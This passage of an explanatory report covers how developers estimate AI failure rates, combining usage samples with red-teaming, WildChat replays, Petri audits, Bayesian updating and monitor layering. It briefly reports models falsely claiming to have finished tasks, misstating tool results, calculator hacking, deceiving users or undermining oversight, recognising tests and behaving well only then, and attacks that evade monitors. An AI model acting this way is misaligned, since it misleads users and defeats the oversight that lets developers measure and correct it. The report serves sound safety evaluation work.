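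The code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits signatories to monitoring their models after release. It lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, bug bounties and "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis". Signatories have to take these examples into account, but the chapter doesn't require them to sample their logs or publish a failure rate. They must estimate the probability and severity of serious harms, but an estimate such as "moderate" is acceptable.

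The chapter also commits signatories to giving enough independent evaluators free access to the model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It makes an exception for models that are about as safe as one already assessed. The promised access is roughly what an outside red team needs, but the chapter doesn't mention usage logs, so evaluators could find out how a model fails without learning how often users encounter those failures. Signatories do have to describe how a model has been and will be used, but in a report to the EU's AI Office.

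### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders who want a usage-weighted rate can try replaying conversations that people have agreed to publish. The best-known collection, WildChat, contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats released.

Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, could check how well this works because they had the private data. They drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each write a new final reply. GPT-5 graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with each model's failure rates in ChatGPT, estimated from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

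For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat estimates were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for replays of recent private conversations. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an average error would put the WildChat estimate at about 24 or 4, and the private-data estimate at about 18 or 6. The WildChat error is surprisingly small for conversations two or three years old. Some WildChat estimates were much further off, with the range covering 95% of them extending to a factor of 11.

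WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did reproduce calculator hacking, a failure specific to GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use.

The estimates were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. These include misstating a tool's results and falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This figure can't be on the same scale as their averages, because six errors that large would push the average for the eight misalignment categories far above the reported 3.6-fold. The discrepancy may arise because a raw ratio can become enormous when one of the two rates is close to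 zero. Their statistical score, which allows for small counts, was also significantly worse for the six categories, so the estimates are less accurate there, though it is unclear by how much.

One would also expect this from the data. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Anthropic's research partners had a related problem. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. The real rates in Sheahan and Carroll's study came from ChatGPT, so nobody has yet shown how well public chats predict failures in a dedicated coding agent.

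Outsiders often can't see a model's written reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as fact, grew about threefold because the grader could no longer see what the model had been unsure about. Evaluators who get access to the reasoning under the EU code could avoid this increase in error.

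An outside group would probably do somewhat worse than these figures suggest. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems as the live product, while an outsider using the API may get different filters, tools and standing instructions. Such differences caused the largest errors in OpenAI's private replay. WildChat's conversations are also with older ChatGPT models, and Williams and colleagues caution that it may predict OpenAI's failure rates better than other companies'. Only those companies can check this, by comparing WildChat estimates with their own logs.

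### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. They gave it no list of categories of misalignment, since companies have different rules.

Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models. Petri works more like a red team than a usage sample, inventing long conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs, and the rank correlation was 0.97. They had to use release dates to infer some of the model names in the published Petri chart.

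Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement but don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave well that also holds in high-stakes situations, in which case ordinary conversations would provide some evidence about rare and serious failures. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults that WildChat also measures, such as making things up or complying too readily. The agreement would then show little about high-stakes behaviour. One way to find out would be to rank the models again using only Petri's results for the most serious misbehaviour and see whether the agreement holds.

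Under either explanation, much of the agreement between the two methods could come from models improving over time. Both methods show a similar trend across successive models, and if newer models do better on both, sorting the models by release date would give nearly the same order. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a stricter test.

The judge is an OpenAI model, so it may also be biased towards replies from other models by the same company. Replacing it with o3 reversed only 5 of the 105 pairs, but o3 is from OpenAI too and could have the same bias. Even a perfect match in rankings would leave the failure rates unknown, because two models can keep their order whether they fail roughly once in 100 replies or once in 100,000.

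## Combining usage samples and adversarial search in a release decision

Before releasing a model, a developer usually has results from both usage samples and adversarial search, and has to decide what they mean together. The two may seem to disagree. For example, a replay of 10,000 conversations might contain no failures, while the red team has a prompt that makes the model fail 90% of the time.

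Someone deciding whether to release an AI system could use adversarial search to find risky kinds of request, then sample those more heavily from real traffic. They could also use the search results to form an initial estimate of the failure rate, then update it with usage samples. Or they could keep the two sets of results separate and set a limit for each.

### Sampling the risky requests more heavily

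The invented chatbot from the first section fails about 4 times per 100,000 requests. If the developer grades 10,000 requests drawn at random, the standard error of her estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is 6.3 failures per 100,000 requests.

She can do better by choosing how many requests to grade in each stratum. The estimate is then

F = Σ W × (k/n),

where W is a stratum's share of traffic, and k is the number of failures among the n requests she graded from it. For a fixed total, the standard error is smallest when n is proportional to W√(q(1 − q)), where q is the stratum's failure rate. She should therefore grade more requests where traffic is heavy and where the outcome is hard to predict.

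| Stratum | Requests in a random sample | Requests in the best allocation | Failures expected in the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 8,987 | 0.09 |
| Sensitive | 99 | 898 | 0.9 |
| Attacks | 1 | 115 | 23 |

The best allocation reduces the standard error only to 3.5 per 100,000, which matches a random sample of 33,000 requests but is still almost as large as the failure rate. Ordinary requests account for a quarter of the failures and 90% of the remaining variance. Even if the developer knew the failure rates for the other two kinds of request exactly and used all 10,000 gradings on ordinary requests, the standard error would be 3.1 per 100,000.

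About 91% of such tests would include no ordinary failure, and their estimates would typically be near 30 per million. Most of the others would include a single ordinary failure, which would add 110 per million to the estimate.

Heavier sampling helps much more when ordinary requests are very safe. If such requests failed once in 10 million instead of once in 100,000, the best allocation would cut the standard error from 5.5 to 0.7 per 100,000. It also helps more when failures under attack do more harm. If each one counts as 100 ordinary failures, more than half of the gradings should go to attacks, and the standard error of the total harm falls about 60-fold compared with a random sample.

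The developer needs a large log to do this. At 100 attacks per million requests, finding 115 attacks takes over a million requests and software to separate the attacks from ordinary requests. Sorting mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If the software puts ten of every 100 attacks in the ordinary group, that group fails slightly more often, and a random sample of the group reflects the higher failure rate on average.

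The best allocation also depends on the failure rates the developer is trying to measure, so she has to start with a guess. Adversarial search can provide one, especially if it looks for kinds of request instead of single prompts. Abstractive red-teaming, a method described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, searches for categories of user queries that reliably make a model depart from its intended character. The developer can count how often such a category appears in her logs, which she can't do for a newly invented prompt.

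OpenAI's LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively") combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out high-value data for safety evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a logistic classifier can turn those numbers into a probability, such as the chance that a conversation contains a failure. The name suggests a loop in which the reasoning model, which is slow and needs a lot of compute, grades some conversations, the classifier, which needs little, is trained on those grades, and the reasoning model then grades the conversations that the classifier ranks highest.

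A method like this can find many more failures for the same grading budget. To get a usage-weighted rate from them, testers need to know each conversation's chance of being chosen, and that chance must be above zero for every conversation. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of a million conversations as suspicious, and these contain 30 of the 40 failures. The developer grades all of them, plus a random 10,000 of the rest. She finds the 30 but has only a 10% chance of seeing any of the other ten. If she sees none, the upper bound from the rule of three is still almost 300 failures among the 990,000 unmarked conversations.

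### Starting from the search and updating on usage

Suppose the developer thinks a model is equally likely to be bad (failing on 1 request in 1,000) or good (failing on 1 in 100,000). A red team then attacks it without success. If the same campaign would have succeeded against 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones, her estimate of the probability that the model is bad falls from 50% to 10%, as in Kaur's example.

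She then grades 3,000 requests sampled from use and finds no failures. A bad model would pass this test with probability 0.999^3,000, or 5%, and a good one with probability 0.99999^3,000, or 97%. Multiplying the odds gives

(0.1/0.9) × (0.0497/0.9704) = 0.0057,

so the chance that the model is bad is now about 0.6%.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is bad |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Clean search | 10% |
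| 3,000 clean usage samples | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.6% |

The search was equivalent to 2,200 additional clean usage samples. That is a significant saving if experts have to grade each reply, but a small one if a language model grades each for a fraction of a cent.

The result assumes that the usage samples are independent and represent future use, and that the grader catches every failure. It also assumes that the developer knows the 90% and 10% figures, which are hard to measure. The most important assumption is that resisting attacks is a sign of failing less often in ordinary use.

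Allowing only two possible rates also makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose the model might instead fail on 1 request in 10,000, that all three rates are equally likely at the start, and that the campaign succeeds against half of the models with this middle rate. After both tests come back clean, the chance of the worst rate is 0.4%, but the chance of the middle rate, which is ten times what the developer hoped for, is still 30%.

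Both tests may also miss the same bad models. Suppose 5% of bad models recognise both tests and behave well throughout, and the campaign still succeeds against 90% of bad models overall. The remaining doubt is then 5.7% instead of 0.6%, and more samples of the same kind barely reduce it.

Dong and colleagues offer a way to get the starting beliefs, or prior, for image classifiers. Some of them had earlier proposed a method for combining knowledge about a machine's components with data from its operation, but had not explained where to get the knowledge about components. Their cell-based failure estimate can supply that knowledge, because it already includes the results of searching near each image for mistakes. No one has an equally direct way to turn a red team's report on a chatbot into a prior.

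### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

Most developers couldn't justify a complete set of starting probabilities (a prior). Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other reliability researchers have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90% sure the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the method then takes every prior consistent with what she stated, updates each one on the test results and uses the most pessimistic result.

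In simple cases, the worst prior is easy to find. Let θ be her confidence that the rate is at most ε, and suppose that after n clean tests she wants to claim that the rate is at most some higher value, b. Her confidence ends up lowest if the model is as likely as possible to pass when the claim is false, and as unlikely as possible to pass when it is true. The worst prior therefore puts all the doubt, 1 − θ, just above b, and all the confidence exactly at ε. Her final confidence is at least

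θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With θ = 90%, ε = 1 in 100,000 and 3,000 clean samples, the formula gives these results.

| Claim about the failure rate | Confidence in the worst case |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 99.4% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 92.2% |
| At most 1 in 50,000 | 90.3% |

The 99.4% confidence in the first row matches the 0.6% doubt in the two-step example, which had already put all its doubt at the worst-case failure rate for a claim of 1 in 1,000. For the stricter claims, the samples barely raise her confidence above the initial 90%. Raising it to 99% for the 1-in-10,000 claim would take about 27,000 clean samples.

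The worst prior depends on the question. If she wants the expected failure rate instead, the doubt raises it most when placed on a rate of about 1 in 2,800, which is high enough to matter but low enough that 3,000 samples would fairly often show no failures. The expected rate is then 23 failures per million, compared with 16 in the two-rate example.

Hardly anyone would literally believe priors like these, which put all their probability on a few points, but they are useful as limits. As the assessor specifies more of her beliefs, the conservative answer moves towards the ordinary Bayesian one, so she can see how much of her confidence comes from evidence and how much from details she assumed for convenience.

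Researchers have also used the method to drop the assumption that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. It derives conservative bounds that allow for this correlation.

According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a conservative assessor who allows for correlation between tests can become less confident as she sees more clean tests, if the earlier evidence is weak.

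An invented example shows how this could happen. After the clean search, the developer is 90% sure that the model is good. She gives a 9% chance to a bad model with independent test results, and a 1% chance to a bad model whose results all come out the same way, perhaps because every test runs under one unusual system prompt. If this last kind of model passes one test, it passes all of them. After 3,000 clean samples, the probability she gives to a bad model falls to 1.6%. After 300,000, it rises to 18%, because a good model with independent results would probably have failed at least once by then, so the lack of failures suggests a problem with the test.

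Testers should gather enough evidence before starting the usage test. For a chatbot, that could mean checking that the prompts, system settings and dates vary enough that their results aren't correlated.

### Setting separate limits

A developer can also set separate release criteria for usage samples and adversarial search. For frequent harms, such as invented facts, the developer sets a limit on the usage-weighted failure rate. For severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, the developer sets a minimum for the effort an attacker needs to cause a failure, and investigates every confirmed failure regardless of how the red team found it.

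The main reason to set separate limits is that nobody knows how many attackers there will be. If attacks on the invented chatbot could make up 10 to 1,000 requests per million, its failure rate could be anywhere from 22 to 220 per million. The effort needed to break the model doesn't depend on that guess. Separate limits also stop trivial improvements from hiding a serious problem. If a new model made five fewer careless mistakes per million requests but gave one more working weapon recipe, its total failure rate would still fall.

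The drawback is that someone still has to weigh the results against each other. A new model might invent half as many facts as the old one but take 100 attempts to break instead of 1,000. Separate limits settle this only if the new model crosses one of them. Otherwise the developer has to make a judgement, and may never write down the reasons for it. Some harms also don't fit either group. Help with fraud, for example, is common enough to count in usage samples and serious enough to attract determined attackers.

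More limits also mean more false alarms. If a safe model is tested against ten independent limits and has a 5% chance of missing any given one, it will miss at least one about 40% of the time. A team that sees this repeatedly will be tempted to explain away missed limits, including one that mattered.

Keeping usage samples and adversarial search separate may also waste information. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking of models from ordinary conversations closely matched one from adversarial audits. If a general tendency to behave well explains the match, each kind of test provides some evidence about what the other measures. Until someone shows that this holds for the most severe harms, it seems safer not to count a low rate of everyday failures in a model's favour when judging the risk of those harms.

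### When attackers change the traffic

If attacks on the invented chatbot become ten times as common, they cause 200 failures per million requests instead of 20. The overall failure rate rises from 40 to about 220 per million, even though the model has not changed.

A developer who has kept a failure rate for each stratum can calculate in advance how a rise in attacks would change the overall failure rate. She can also work backwards from the highest rate she will accept. If that is 100 failures per million requests, she can set an alarm for when attacks reach 400 per million.

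The calculation assumes that attackers send more of the same mixture. If they instead share the prompt that succeeds 90% of the time, 67 extra uses per million would put the chatbot over the limit of 100 failures. The alarm therefore has to count known successful attacks separately from attempts in general.

Updating on usage samples works badly here, because the final 0.6% doubt is about the failure rate in the old traffic. Suppose the model is good, and half of its 10 failures per million requests come from attacks. With ten times as many attacks, it fails 55 times per million, or about once in 18,000 requests, a rate the developer considered in neither of her hypotheses. To account for this change, she would have to update her beliefs about each stratum separately, which requires many more starting assumptions.

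Separate limits on attacker effort remain valid when the number of attackers changes, as long as the attackers' skills and tools stay the same. The developer can't estimate the expected harm from these limits alone, so she also needs the stratum's share of traffic to decide how many people should review abuse.

### When a fix covers only the prompts found

Suppose the developer trains the chatbot to refuse the 115 attacks she graded, then runs them again. If it now refuses them all, the estimate falls from 40 to 20 failures per million. But if the training taught it to refuse only those wordings, fresh attacks might still succeed 18% of the time, which would make the true rate 38 per million. She can catch this by drawing new attacks from the logs each time she tests a fix.

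The updating method goes wrong less visibly when a red team reuses its old prompts after a fix, because those prompts are much less likely to break a bad model. Suppose the team's chance of success falls from 90% to 20% against bad models and from 10% to 5% against good ones. A clean search then lowers the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is bad only from 50% to 46%, and 3,000 clean usage samples lower it to 4.1%. If she keeps using the old figures, her estimate will be 0.6%. The usage samples also have to come from the repaired model.

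When a release decision sets separate limits for usage samples and adversarial search, people may mistake a list of closed findings for evidence of safety. A new search by people who haven't seen the fix gives much better evidence, because it measures how much effort it now takes to find a failure.

Fixes sometimes help beyond the cases that prompted them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks misbehaved during limited internal use. The company built adversarial evaluations from the incidents, aiming to match the kinds and lengths of task in real use. OpenAI found that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging evidence for alternating between usage samples and adversarial search. However, OpenAI also added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more visibility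 and control, so the evaluations may account for only part of the improvement.

### When the logs contain nothing like the new use

In the same episode, the model had gained an ability that older models lacked, and OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured the new failures. The company paused access to the model when they appeared. It attributes part of the risk to persistence, because a model that keeps working has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a task with 500 actions goes wrong about 5% of the time. Logs of short conversations would contain almost no sign of this risk.

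In a stratified estimate, the new use is a stratum with an unknown share of traffic. Red teamers can test the ability to get a rough idea of how it fails, but they can't find out how much people will use it. If it makes up 1% of requests and fails on 1% of them, it adds 100 failures per million and more than triples the invented chatbot's rate. The developer can at least publish a range of such scenarios, as long as she doesn't present the lowest one as a forecast.

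Bayesian updating doesn't help here because clean samples of old uses provide little evidence about a new one. Anyone who multiplies the odds anyway will become confident about requests they never tested. Separate limits don't provide the missing number, though they make it easier to notice that it's missing.

The only way to get usage data on a new ability is to let some people use it. A small release limits the damage and shows the developer what people try to do, although early users may be more skilled or careful than later ones. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some unforeseen failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. She uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose failures from how users respond to a reply.

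A user who writes "that file doesn't exist" gives the grader a clue to a failure that nobody had to list in advance. Grading usage samples is less likely to catch harms that users welcome, such as agreement with a delusion, or actions that an agent takes while nobody is watching. Red teams can look for those, and failures found in usage can give them new places to start.

### What developers do now

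OpenAI mostly keeps evidence from usage samples separate from evidence from adversarial search. *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the work into fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment (which includes deployment simulation), and adversarial auditing (which includes stress-testing). The GPT-6 Astra system card likewise reports both a failure rate from replayed work and success rates for attacks.

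Usage and search still influence each other before the final report. LASER searches for valuable test cases, and the long-running model's evaluations came from incidents in use. Anthropic has tried to make its adversarial audits more like real work by giving the auditing model resources from real deployments. It measures realism with a "realism win rate", which is based on how hard it is to tell an audit transcript from a real one. Greater realism makes an audit that finds no problems better evidence, but it doesn't show how often the audited situations occur.

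A safety case combines the evidence more explicitly, in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence attached to each claim. Dong and colleagues' framework begins with a systematic review of what could go wrong, then works backwards from each accident to the component failures that could cause it. The overall target might be that the machine is at least as safe as a human or a system without AI. Each component then gets a numerical limit, and the developer keeps checking the key numbers after release.

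A chatbot developer could use the same structure. Suppose the invented chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, including 10,000 attacks. If 20% of the attacks get past the model and a separate monitor stops 95% of those, 100 harmful replies a day reach users. The number of attacks comes from the logs, the 20% from the red team, and the 95% from a test of the monitor. Anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the number they doubt.

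The monitor's figure is probably the least reliable. Attacks that fool the model may also be the most likely to fool the monitor, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the monitor stops 95% of harmful replies in general but only half of those produced by successful attacks, 1,000 a day get through. The developer therefore has to test the monitor on attacks that have succeeded against the model.
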